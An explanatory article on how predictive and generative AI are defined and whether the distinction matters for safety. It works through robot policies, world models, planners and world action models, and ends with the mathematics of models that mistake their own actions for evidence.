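# Predictive and generative AI: whether they differ in safety, and how robots blur the line

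## What predictive and generative AI mean

Predictive AI forecasts or classifies something, such as an equipment failure, a diagnosis or a person's future behaviour. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images, video or sequences of motion. A bank's credit-scoring software is predictive, while chatbots and image generators are generative. People who sort AI systems this way often assign each class its own dangers and safeguards, so it matters a good deal how a system is classified.

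Many robots now run a learned model that predicts what a skilled human operator would do next, and the robot's motors then carry out the prediction. Whether that model is predictive or generative depends on what the two words mean, and people use them in at least three ways. Some people classify a system by what it is for, some by the kind of probability its model represents, and some by how much detail the model has to predict. The same system can be predictive by its use and generative by its mathematics.

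### Sorting by use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts AI systems by purpose in *COSAiS Use Cases*, a web page about securing them. It describes generative AI as creating new content in response to a user's prompts, using patterns from large datasets. It describes predictive AI as analysing historical data to predict future outcomes, trends or behaviours. Its examples of predictive AI include recommendation and classification services, and automated decisions such as reviewing résumés or underwriting credit.

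Two worked examples in a draft by NIST (2026) make the predictive class more concrete. In one, a model analyses sensor data from machinery, predicts failures, and automatically issues work orders for preventive maintenance. In the other, a model scans résumés, predicts which candidates would succeed, and carries out the first round of screening. Neither system stops at a forecast. A technician goes out to a machine, or an applicant never reaches an interview, because of what the model predicted. (The names have since changed. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, so NIST now writes "Predictive SI" and "Generative SI". Its earlier documents keep the old terms.)

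*CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world settings, defines the two terms similarly, but its predictive AI is a system whose primary function is to produce predictions. The word "primary" allows for systems that do both. NIST also lists AI agents, which make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision, separately from the two classes. A robot that tidies a room by itself seems to fit that description at least as well as it fits "predictive" or "generative".

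In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) define predictive AI more narrowly, as AI that forecasts people's futures, for example whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether an applicant will do well in a job. In a Princeton Engineering interview, *‘AI Snake Oil’*, Narayanan adds that governments and companies use such forecasts to make life-altering decisions about people. The book imagines a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bikes, trucks and spacecraft, and people argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT and a bank's loan software differ just as much in "how they work, what they're used for and by whom, and how they fail".

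That is a smaller class than NIST's. A model that forecasts a pump's failure is predictive AI under NIST's definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that predictive AI often does not work concerns forecasts about people. Applying it to a robot that predicts where a mug will slide would require separate evidence.

Sorting by use also means that a model can change class without being modified. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on each class of system, points out that generative models can also do predictive tasks such as sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. The same language model is therefore generative when it writes a film review and predictive when it judges whether a review is favourable.

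### Sorting by probability

Statisticians instead classify models by the probability distribution each one represents. A discriminative model represents only p(y|x), the probability of y given x. For a model that labels animal photographs, x is the photograph and y is the label, "cat" or "dog". *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) describes such a discriminative network as having in effect learned to draw a line between the dogs and the cats. Vassilev and colleagues count most predictive AI models as discriminative. A generative model represents p(x), the distribution of the photographs, or p(x|c), the distribution of photographs that meet some condition c, such as a user's prompt.

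To see the difference, suppose an animal shelter has 100 animals, and the staff record only each animal's species and ear shape.

| | Pointed ears | Floppy ears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Dogs | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

A discriminative model of this shelter needs two numbers. Of the 48 animals with pointed ears, 36 are cats, so p(cat|pointed) = 36/48 = 0.75. Of the 52 with floppy ears, 4 are cats, so p(cat|floppy) = 4/52, or about 0.08. These numbers are enough to guess any animal's species from its ears, but not to make up a new animal, because they leave out how common each kind of ear is. If the shelter had ten times as many pointed-eared animals, in the same mix of cats and dogs, p(cat|pointed) would still be 0.75, but the share of animals with pointed ears would rise from 48% to 90%.

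A generative model has that missing information. It can sample a new animal, which will have pointed ears 48% of the time. If a user asks for a cat, it can sample from p(ears|cat), which gives pointed ears 36 times in 40. An image generator works similarly, with a written prompt in place of "cat" and perhaps a million pixel values in place of one ear shape.

Anyone who has the whole table can also work out 36/48, so a model of the joint distribution p(x,y) can classify as well as generate. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* gives the example of Bayesian networks, a much older type of model that can in principle do both. However, *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) treats drawing a sample and calculating a probability as separate tasks, because some models can do only one of them. A generative adversarial network, a type of image generator,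 produces a picture without calculating its probability. So a system that generates plausible outputs does not necessarily provide a trustworthy probability for each one, which a safety engineer would want.

The notation does not set a boundary between classifiers and generative models, and this matters for robots. The expressions p(y|x) and p(x|c) have the same form, since each is the probability of one thing given another. People tend to call a model a classifier when its output is one word from a short list, and generative when its output is a whole image.

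Many image generators draw their samples by removing noise step by step. These are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a real image and mix it with random noise:

noisy image = √a × clean image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and it predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise, which is an ordinary regression task. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. Generation is therefore a series of predictions, and Tewari explains that it can take hundreds of rounds. Different starting noise leads to different images, and a prompt, which the network receives as an extra input, steers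 the result towards the request.

### Sorting by what the model predicts

Research on world models uses the two words in another way. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change, usually given an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. It distinguishes observation-space models from latent-space models. An observation-space model predicts the next observation itself, such as the pixels of the next camera frame. A latent-space model compresses each observation into a much shorter list of numbers and predicts only the next list.

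When a glass rolls off a table, a model that predicts every pixel has to produce the reflections on the glass, the grain of the wood and, a moment later, the position of every fragment on the floor. A model that predicts a summary only needs the equivalent of "the glass is on the floor, broken". V-JEPA, which learns from videos, predicts summaries and never reconstructs the pixels. Researchers in this area often reserve "generative" for models that output pixels and call the others predictive, even though both kinds make predictions in the everyday sense. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist most associated with the summary approach, also claims that it is safer.

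A summary can leave out information that the robot needs. In an extreme case described by Zhu, the model compresses every observation to the same constant. It then predicts the next summary perfectly, but its predictions contain no information about the glass. Zhu calls a summary control-sufficient if an agent with only the summary can do as well as one with the full history. Low prediction error alone does not show that a summary is control-sufficient. If the summary omits a child's hand next to the glass, a robot that plans with it has no way to avoid the hand, however small the error.

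Language models are trained to predict text and then used to generate it. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a real text. After "the cup is on the", for example, it might give "table" a probability of 0.6, "shelf" 0.3 and "floor" 0.1. If the real next word is "table", the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If it is "floor", the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training adjusts the model until the average penalty is small. This is forecasting in a strict sense, because each prediction has a right answer.

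When the model generates text, there is no right answer to compare its output with. The program draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so drawing one word at a time amounts to drawing a whole text from p(x). *No AI Without PI!* (2025) introduces generative AI through next-word prediction and describes the boundaries between types of AI as "not crisp".

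In training, the model always continues real text, but in use it continues text that it produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Tewari notes that it can make the output worse. A wrong word early on becomes part of the input for everything after it.

### A robot arm that clears a table

The same mismatch appears when the output is a movement. For example, a robot arm with a camera and a gripper might stand at a table with a mug, a plate and a glass on it. A person steers the arm by remote control to clear the table a few hundred times, while a computer records what the camera shows and what the person makes the arm do at each moment.

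A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns observations into actions. Zhu defines it as a probability distribution over actions, given the task and the history of observations and actions so far. A policy that always returns the same action in the same situation is a special case. An action can consist of as few as seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the gripper and one for opening or closing it. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. In Zhu's notation, training maximises the sum of log π(a|h, g) over all recorded examples, where π is the policy, a the action, h the history and g the task. This is the language model's objective with actions in place of words, and Zhu remarks that one can view the policy as an "action model".

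So a model of p(action|observation) controls the arm. Suppose the mug stands on the left and the model returns "3 cm left, 1 cm down, gripper open". As a forecast, this means that the demonstrator would have moved that way in this situation. But the same numbers also go to the motors as a command, and there may be a glass 3 cm to the left. A correct forecast can be a bad command if the demonstrator was careless, and a wrong one can be harmless if the arm simply takes another route to the mug.

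Sorting by use does not settle whether this model is predictive or generative, because it gives no forecast to a human reader and its output is motion, which may not count as content. Sorting by probability does not settle it either, because a policy can be built both ways. A regression policy returns one action for each observation and is trained to minimise average error, much like any other predictive model. A generative policy draws its action from a learned distribution. Both kinds can learn from the same demonstrations by behaviour cloning, and *VITA* (2025) reports that recent work on behaviour cloning has widely adopted generative modelling.

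Generative policies often use methods taken directly from image generators. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) recounts that diffusion models began as a method for generating images and that researchers then adapted them to behaviour cloning, where the denoised sample is the action the robot executes. In *VLS* (2026), the sample is a whole trajectory. The network starts from random numbers and uses the camera's observation and a written instruction to remove noise until a clean path remains. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) states explicitly that such a policy imitates the expert's distribution. The robot acts on samples from the learned version. Such a policy predicts what the demonstrator would do by generating a motion, so it is hard to see how anyone could separate prediction from generation here.

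The contrast between pixels and summaries applies to a world model of the table, which would predict what happens to the glass if the arm moves left, but hardly to the policy, which outputs seven numbers and no picture.

### Tests and safety profiles

An engineer can test the arm's policy with or without letting the arm move. In an open-loop test, she gives the policy a recorded image, measures how far its action is from the demonstrator's, and goes on to the next recorded image, which is the same whatever the policy outputs. In a closed-loop test, the arm carries out each action, and the next image shows the result, including any mistakes.

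The two tests can give very different results. Zhu points out that a policy learns from histories that the demonstrators produced but runs on histories that it produces itself. A small mistake can therefore lead it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one. This is called compounding error, and an open-loop test misses it because every stored image comes from a demonstration. A policy can also do badly on an open-loop test but work well in practice. If it grasps the mug from the right, where the demonstrator grasped it from the left, it gets a poor score but may still clear the table. Zhu also notes that a world model's errors in situations that the robot actually reaches can matter more than larger errors elsewhere.

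Like robots, NIST's résumé screener is part of a feedback loop. It learns from the interviews and hires that follow its screening, so its predictions influence which data it receives next. A test on old résumés would not measure that influence.

A system's safety profile is the set of ways it can cause harm, how likely and severe those harms are, and which tests and safeguards catch them. Vassilev and colleagues define risk similarly, by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, but their catalogue covers only deliberate attacks, while a safety profile also includes ordinary inaccuracy. The arm's profile would include the gripper crushing a glass because the policy misjudged where the glass was, as well as a sticker designed to confuse the camera. It would also include whether an open-loop test could have revealed either problem before the arm touched anything.

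The safety profile belongs to the whole system in its setting. The same policy has a different profile when it moves glasses beside a child than when it moves foam blocks behind a fence. The labels "predictive" and "generative" would be useful in safety work only if we could learn something from them about the profile that we could not learn from the task and the setting.

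## How robots combine prediction and generation

Robots use learned models to control their motors in several ways. Some run a policy that turns camera images directly into motor commands. Others first test possible actions in a world model, or generate a video of the task and work out which motions would produce it. Only motor commands move the robot, so for each design it matters what the model predicts, what it generates, and how much of either ends up in those commands.

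### From a camera image to a motor command

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers build it on a model already trained on images and text, so it can often recognise objects that appear in none of its robot demonstrations. Examples include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0 ("pi-zero").

Suppose π0 controls the arm that clears the table, and someone types "put the mug in the sink". The model receives the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current joint angles. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of target joint angles. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of robot learning, a chunk covers half a second to two seconds, with 10 to 50 targets per second. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, each target has eight numbers, so a one-second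 chunk at 50 targets per second has 400.

π0 generates those numbers by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method that image generators use. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, set out the training step for another robot policy that uses flow matching. The program mixes a demonstrated chunk with random noise:

noisy chunk = (1 − t) × demonstrated chunk + t × noise

Here t is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the noisy chunk, t and the observation, and learns to predict the noise minus the demonstrated chunk. For example, if one number in the chunk has a demonstrated value of 0.4 and a noise value of −1.2, the mixture at t = 0.5 is −0.4, and the correct prediction is −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. Subtracting half of that prediction from the mixture gives the demonstrated value, 0.4.

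When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated value to recover, so the program starts from pure noise, as an image generator does. In Yuan and colleagues' system, it turns the noise into a chunk of actions in ten steps. Depending on the noise, the chunk may have the robot grasp the mug from the left or from the right. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines every robot policy as a model that predicts actions, and describes generative policies as making this prediction by conditional generation.

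The 400 numbers do not go straight to the motors. Up to a thousand times a second, a control loop called a servo compares each target with the measured joint and calculates a torque, or turning force:

torque = k₁ × (error in angle) + k₂ × (error in speed)

Engineers fix k₁ and k₂ in advance, and a still faster loop turns the torque into electric current. The policy therefore sets where the arm should go, while the servo determines how hard it pushes. Zhang and Deng point out that a servo cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle. If a person's hand holds a joint 2° short of its target and later targets widen the gap to 6°, the first term of the torque triples. The arm pushes harder until something yields or the robot reaches a limit. A chunk could match the demonstrator's motion perfectly and still press hard on a hand that was not there during the demonstration.

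A vision-language-action model needs 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, so many robots carry out one chunk while they compute the next. The robot does not adjust the current chunk to new images, so only the servo responds if someone bumps the table. The next chunk may also not follow smoothly from the current one. Real-time chunking addresses this by fixing the actions that the robot will carry out during the computation, then generating the rest of the new chunk to fit them.

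How a policy encodes its actions also affects what happens when the arm slips. Some policies return offsets, such as "3 cm left of here", and others return fixed positions. If the arm slips by 1 cm, every later offset starts from the wrong place and the error persists. A fixed position brings the arm back at the next step, but it only makes sense for one body or mounting.

Humanoids have another controller between the policy and the servos. In *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the policy returns a reference motion, and a whole-body controller adapts it to keep the robot balanced. If the reference motion includes leaning and reaching at the same time, the controller may reduce the lean, which moves the hand away from the position the policy specified. Because the controller can change the learned model's output, testing the model without its controllers would miss part of what the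 robot does.

### Planning in an abstract space

In model predictive control, a program predicts the results of many possible plans, carries out the first step of the best one, takes a new picture and plans again. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to real robot arms, using a model from Meta that does not predict pixels.

The researchers trained the system in two stages. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers that describe them, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video, and the system learned to predict the encoder's description of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm, including failed attempts. The predictor takes the current description and an action, and outputs the next description.

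These descriptions are abstract because the training favours things that the model can predict, such as the path of a moving object, over things it cannot, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. They are also long. A frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and its description has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers, nearly twice as many.

To make the arm act, a person supplies a photograph of the goal, for example a cup in the gripper. The program then works as follows:

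1. It encodes the goal photograph and the current camera image.
2. It draws 800 candidate actions at random from a bell curve. Each is a change in the gripper's position, angle and opening, with a movement of at most about 13 cm.
3. The predictor calculates the description that would follow each candidate.
4. The program scores each candidate by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted description and the goal's description. A lower score is better.
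5. It moves the centre of the bell curve to the average of the best candidates, adjusts its width to match their spread, and draws again. It does this ten times.
6. It sends the centre of the final curve to the arm's controller, waits for the arm to move, takes a new picture and starts again.

For longer plans, each candidate is a sequence of actions, and the arm still carries out only the first action. The score has no separate penalty for hitting things, although engineers could add one.

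The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this family of models as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. That label fits the world model, but the planner that uses it still generates 8,000 random candidates for each action. It draws them from a bell curve rather than from a learned distribution of human behaviour. The robot executes whichever action the world model scores best, so a prediction error can lead it to take a bad action that no demonstrator ever took.

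Planning again after each step corrects some of these errors. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the predictor scored a movement of about 5 cm highest. A robot that took only that step would stop halfway, but it can cover the remaining distance if it looks again and replans. In three reaching tests, the gripper always came within 4 cm of its goal.

Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained by behaviour cloning. In one laboratory they also compared it with a planner that used Cosmos, a video generator, as its world model. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory, so a single trial changes a laboratory's result for that task by ten percentage points and the average of the two laboratories by five.

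| Task | Octo, average of both labs | V-JEPA 2, average of both labs | V-JEPA 2, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
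| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though the Cosmos planner tried only a tenth as many candidates. Each candidate took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task took more than an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2.

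These results show that planning with generated video was impractical on one graphics processor in 2025. They are weaker evidence that predicting pixels gives worse plans, because the Cosmos planner had far fewer candidates to choose from, and the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. People also did part of the planning in the pick-and-place tasks by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages, and the program switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The table reports completed tasks but not the rate of collisions or dropped cups.

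Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a much smaller planner of this kind. Its world model describes each frame with only 192 numbers, and its encoder and predictor learn together from scratch. To stop the encoder from giving every frame the same description, the researchers added a second term to the training objective:

loss = prediction error + 0.1 × penalty

The penalty is small when the descriptions of different frames spread out like a bell curve in every direction. The program checks 1,024 random directions. Identical descriptions would form a single spike in each direction, so the penalty would be large.

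LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a planner that relies on a large pretrained image encoder. LeWorldModel was tested only in simulation, where it did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and moving a two-jointed arm, slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse at the simplest task, moving between two rooms.

The researchers also trained a separate network to turn the 192 numbers back into pictures. The pictures showed the overall scene, but in predicted sequences they did not fully preserve fine details such as the angle of the gripper. An engineer could easily miss this loss of detail, because the planner itself produces no pictures to inspect. In another test, the model's prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. Insensitivity to colour would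 be harmful in a robot that has to stop at red lights, though it is harmless in one that pushes blocks.

LeWorldModel predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in, so errors build up over a long plan. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) trained a version that directly predicts the result of a whole series of actions. It raised the average success rate and cut planning time from about 33.7 seconds to 16.1. Gao and Xu measured the 33.7 seconds by running the original LeWorldModel themselves. Maes and colleagues timed that model at under a second with a different planning set-up, so the ratios between times within each paper are more informative than the times themselves.

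### From generated video to action

Some robots use a video generator to propose what should happen. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) calls the most direct version "imagine-then-execute". A video model generates a short video from the current image and the instruction, for example of the arm carrying a mug to the sink. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, then infers which actions would lead from the real image to the generated frames. Only those actions are sent to the controller.

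Suppose that, given a photograph of the table, the video model shows the arm reaching for the mug from the left in 60% of its videos and from the right in 40%. The robot usually generates one video and follows it, so it reaches from the left about 60% of the time. Generating the video therefore determines the side, and the inverse dynamics model then only has to calculate the actions that match it.

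This arrangement lets engineers train the two networks on different data. The video model can learn how objects move from ordinary videos, and only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings with robot actions. But Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in the generated video can carry over into the robot's actions. If the video shows the gripper passing through a glass, the inverse dynamics model may return exactly that path.

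Generating a full film also takes time, so some designs run the video model only partway and pass its internal numbers to the action network. These designs are faster, but they leave no film for a person to check.

In *Action Images* (Zhen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), researchers train a video generator to produce a robot's motor commands as video, together with video of the scene. To make the training videos, they convert each action, a set of seven numbers, into three points in space, one for the gripper's position and two for the directions in which it points. They draw the points as blurred spots in different colours, as seen from several cameras, and store the gripper's opening in the faint blue background.

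To recover an action, a program finds the centre of a spot in the main camera's picture and draws a line from the camera through it into the room. The spot doesn't show how far along the line the point lies, so the program tries points along it and chooses the one that best matches the spot in a second camera's picture. Three such points give the gripper's position and angle. Zhen and colleagues found that the precision of the command depends mainly on the resolution of the pictures and how closely the program samples the line.

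The distinction between models that output pixels and models that output abstract predictions does not help much here, because the robot uses the pixels as its command. If a blurred spot appears in the wrong place, the arm moves to the wrong place. Zhen and colleagues note that even a model that generates plausible videos can fail to act well in an unfamiliar setting.

### One network with four uses

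A world action model learns to predict both future observations and the robot's own actions. *Unified World Models*, by Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), shows how closely the two tasks are related. Each training example contains the current image, an action chunk, and the images that follow. In each training step, the program adds noise to the action chunk and the future images, choosing the amount for each independently. The network receives the clean current image and both noisy parts, and learns to predict the noise in each. The training loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

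The two noise settings control what information the network has. It takes a part without noise as given and gets no information from a part that is pure noise. After training, engineers can choose which task the network performs by changing the setting for each part.

| Use | Noise on the action | Noise on the future images | Question about the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Starts at maximum and falls to zero | Stays at maximum | What would the demonstrator do now? |
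| Video generator | Stays at maximum | Starts at maximum and falls to zero | What is likely to happen next? |
| Forward predictor | Zero, because the action is given | Starts at maximum and falls to zero | What will happen if the arm moves left? |
| Inverse predictor | Starts at maximum and falls to zero | Zero, because the images are given | Which action would lead to this picture? |

The four uses sample from p(a|o), p(o′|o), p(o′|o,a) and p(a|o,o′), where o is the current image, a is the action and o′ is the future images. The network uses the same parameters, the numbers it learned in training, each time. All four uses are generative in the probabilistic sense, because each draws a sample by removing noise. The forward predictor, p(o′|o,a), looks predictive if classified by purpose, but it works the same way as the video generator, p(o′|o).

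Which output the robot carries out matters more for safety. The policy and the inverse predictor produce actions that could go straight to the arm. A wrong video from the video generator or the forward predictor has no physical effect unless another part of the system acts on it. The same network can therefore have two quite different safety profiles, depending on two settings and on where engineers send the output.

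Zhu and colleagues trained the policy on 2,000 robot recordings and tested it on five tasks with a real arm. They compared it with a diffusion policy that learned from the same recordings but predicted only actions. At stacking bowls under familiar conditions, their policy succeeded in 86% of trials and the diffusion policy in 48%. Adding 2,000 videos with no record of the actions to the training data raised their policy's success rate to 92%. On two tasks with unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds or clutter, the version trained with the extra videos succeeded in 36 of 60 further trials, the version without them in 23, and the diffusion policy in 18. The two policies did about equally well when they learned only from demonstrations of the task being tested, which suggests that the gain came from learning to predict images on the larger dataset.

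The researchers also compared the policy with the inverse predictor in simulation. They gave the inverse predictor the future images from a recorded demonstration and had it reproduce the motion. Within the length of the recording, the inverse predictor completed one task in 65% of attempts, compared with 47% for the policy. With much more time, the policy completed every attempt. It had strayed from the recorded path and then recovered, so its distance from the recording would have been a poor predictor of whether it could finish the task.

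### World action models on real robots

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) adapts an existing video generator by inserting extra frames into its sequence of compressed video frames. Instead of pictures, the extra frames contain the robot's joint readings, an action chunk and a value, which is a number that estimates how good a future state is. The model can then produce an action, the state that should follow it, and the value of that state, in that order. It can serve as a policy if the robot carries out the action immediately, or as part of a planner if a program first compares several actions by their predicted values.

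DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) of NVIDIA describe in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, generates the film and the actions together. They write the joint probability as a product:

p(film and actions | past) = p(film | past) × p(actions | past and film)

An imagine-then-execute robot uses a video model to generate a video and an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from it. The probability of a video and an action together is the product of the two models' probabilities. If a video has a probability of 0.6 and an action has a probability of 0.9 given that video, the pair has a probability of 0.54. DreamZero uses one network to remove noise from the video and the actions at the same time, and Ye and colleagues report that its actions closely match its videos. They also found that better videos led to better actions, so improvements and errors in the video can both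 carry over into the robot's motion.

After the robot carries out a chunk, DreamZero replaces the generated frames in its memory with frames from the robot's camera. The robot can therefore continue from what actually happened, while a language model has to continue from its own earlier words. The replacement stops errors from building up in the generated video, but it cannot undo the movement. If the arm has knocked over a glass, the new frames will show a situation that may be missing from the training data.

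Speed was a major obstacle because DreamZero has 14 billion parameters. Without optimization, it takes around five seconds to produce each chunk. The researchers made it 38 times faster, and it now produces about seven per second. In tests on real robots, it made more than twice as much progress on new tasks and in new surroundings as leading vision-language-action models.

Yuan and colleagues asked whether such a robot needs to generate the video at all. Fast-WAM learns to predict future video during training but generates none when it acts. This is possible because the part that produces actions has no access to the future frames, even in training. After training, engineers can remove those frames, run the video network once on the current image, and use its internal numbers to generate an action chunk.

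The researchers compared this version with two that generate video while acting and one trained without video prediction. The table gives average success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboTwin and LIBERO.

| Version | Learns to predict video | Generates video when acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
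| Video first, then actions | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video generation when the robot acts made little difference to average scores, while removing video from training lowered them by 8 points on RoboTwin and about 4 on LIBERO. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. So most of the benefit seems to come from learning to predict, and little from generating the prediction when the robot acts. The differences were much larger on some individual tasks. In the standard version of the simulated microwave task, Fast-WAM opened the door in 62% of trials, compared with 3% for the version that generates video and actions together. But both versions that generate video did better than Fast-WAM at moving a stapler onto a pad.

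Fast-WAM computes a chunk of actions in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 milliseconds for the version that generates video first. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 19 cm in 190 milliseconds and 81 cm in 810. Skipping the video may therefore make the robot safer around people, but it also removes a forecast that someone could check. Fast-WAM is also hard to label as predictive or generative, because it generates video during training but outputs only actions in use, and it still generates those actions by removing noise.

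### Robots in late 2026

Newer world action models differ in what they predict and how quickly they act. HWAM, the humanoid system with the whole-body controller, predicts each action together with the position the robot's body will actually reach. It sends only the actions to the controller, but the predicted positions help the network learn how the controller changes those actions. On a candy-picking task with a real humanoid, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.6% for HWAM and 43.3% for Fast-WAM.

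*ZimaBlue* (2026), from Joy Future Academy, uses two networks. A large, slow one models how the scene will change, and one a tenth of its size combines that information with the latest camera image to generate actions 30 times a second. On tasks absent from its training data, the system succeeded 36.1% of the time when trained only on recordings from the target robot. Recordings from other robots raised this to 46.1%, and 120,000 hours of video, mostly without any record of actions, raised it to 77.8%.

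A factory robot may do better than this, because a production line has less varied situations than a home. But a robot that packs parts with 95% success would still fail about 50 times in 1,000 attempts, and the success rate would not show whether a failure left a part in its tray or hit a worker with it. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat safety and successful performance as separate things to measure, because a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan.

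General-purpose language models can also help control robots. Gao and colleagues describe language models that choose among skills a robot already has. People who classify AI by its use would call such a model generative when it writes an essay, and they would have no obvious reason to change the label when it chooses a robot's next movement.

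## What mathematics says about acting on predictions

Engineers usually test a forecast on data that the forecast did not affect. Once a robot or a hospital acts on the forecast, it does affect the data, and a model that was right about everything can start to fail. Researchers have proved that this can happen when a model treats its own action as evidence about the world, when small errors carry a robot away from the situations it was trained on, and when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Each proof has its own assumptions, and only some of those assumptions concern the type of model.

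### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the game, which show which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand.

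Suppose the expert plays 100 rounds, and the prize is in box 1 in 50 of them. She opens box 1 in those 50 rounds and box 2 in the other 50, and she finds the prize every time. The model learns that she opens box 1 with probability 1/2, and that the box she opens contains the prize with probability 1. Both forecasts are correct. When she opens box 1, the calculation is:

p(prize) = p(prize in box 1 | she opened box 1) × 1 + p(prize in box 2 | she opened box 1) × 0 = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

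Now the model plays. It imitates the expert by drawing a box from its forecast of what she would do, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose the coin picks box 1. If the program feeds this choice back into the model as though the expert had made it, the calculation stays the same, and the model again predicts the prize with probability 1. But a coin toss gives no information about where the prize is, so the right calculation is:

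p(prize) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. It comes from confusing conditioning with intervening. Conditioning on "box 1 opened" means looking only at the 50 rounds in which the expert opened box 1, all of which yielded a prize. Intervening means imagining that box 1 was opened in all 100 rounds, wherever the prize was, which would have yielded only 50 prizes. Similarly, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

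The mistake can persist even when the model observes its own failures. Another example from the same work has five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert happens to play machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best started at 20% and should fall to about 8% after the loss. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert's supposed preference outweighs the loss. In one simulated run, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In all three runs where the program treated past actions as interventions, the model ended up playing mostly machine 1.

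For a robot, the hidden information might be which of two drawers the cutlery belongs in. The demonstrator knows, but the camera doesn't show it. A policy trained on her recordings picks a drawer at random. Once the gripper is above the left drawer, the image resembles recordings in which that drawer was correct, so the policy continues as if it were correct now. This can happen even if the policy receives only the latest image, since the image includes the gripper. A world model trained only on these recordings would have the same flaw. It would predict success for both drawers, so a planner that used it would have no reason to check first. Recordings of someone opening drawers at random would correct the world model, because they would include failures.

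If the camera can read labels on the drawers, the problem disappears. The label already shows which drawer is right, so the robot's choice adds no evidence, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. In general, this holds when the robot observes everything the expert used to make her choice. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings where observations are informative enough.

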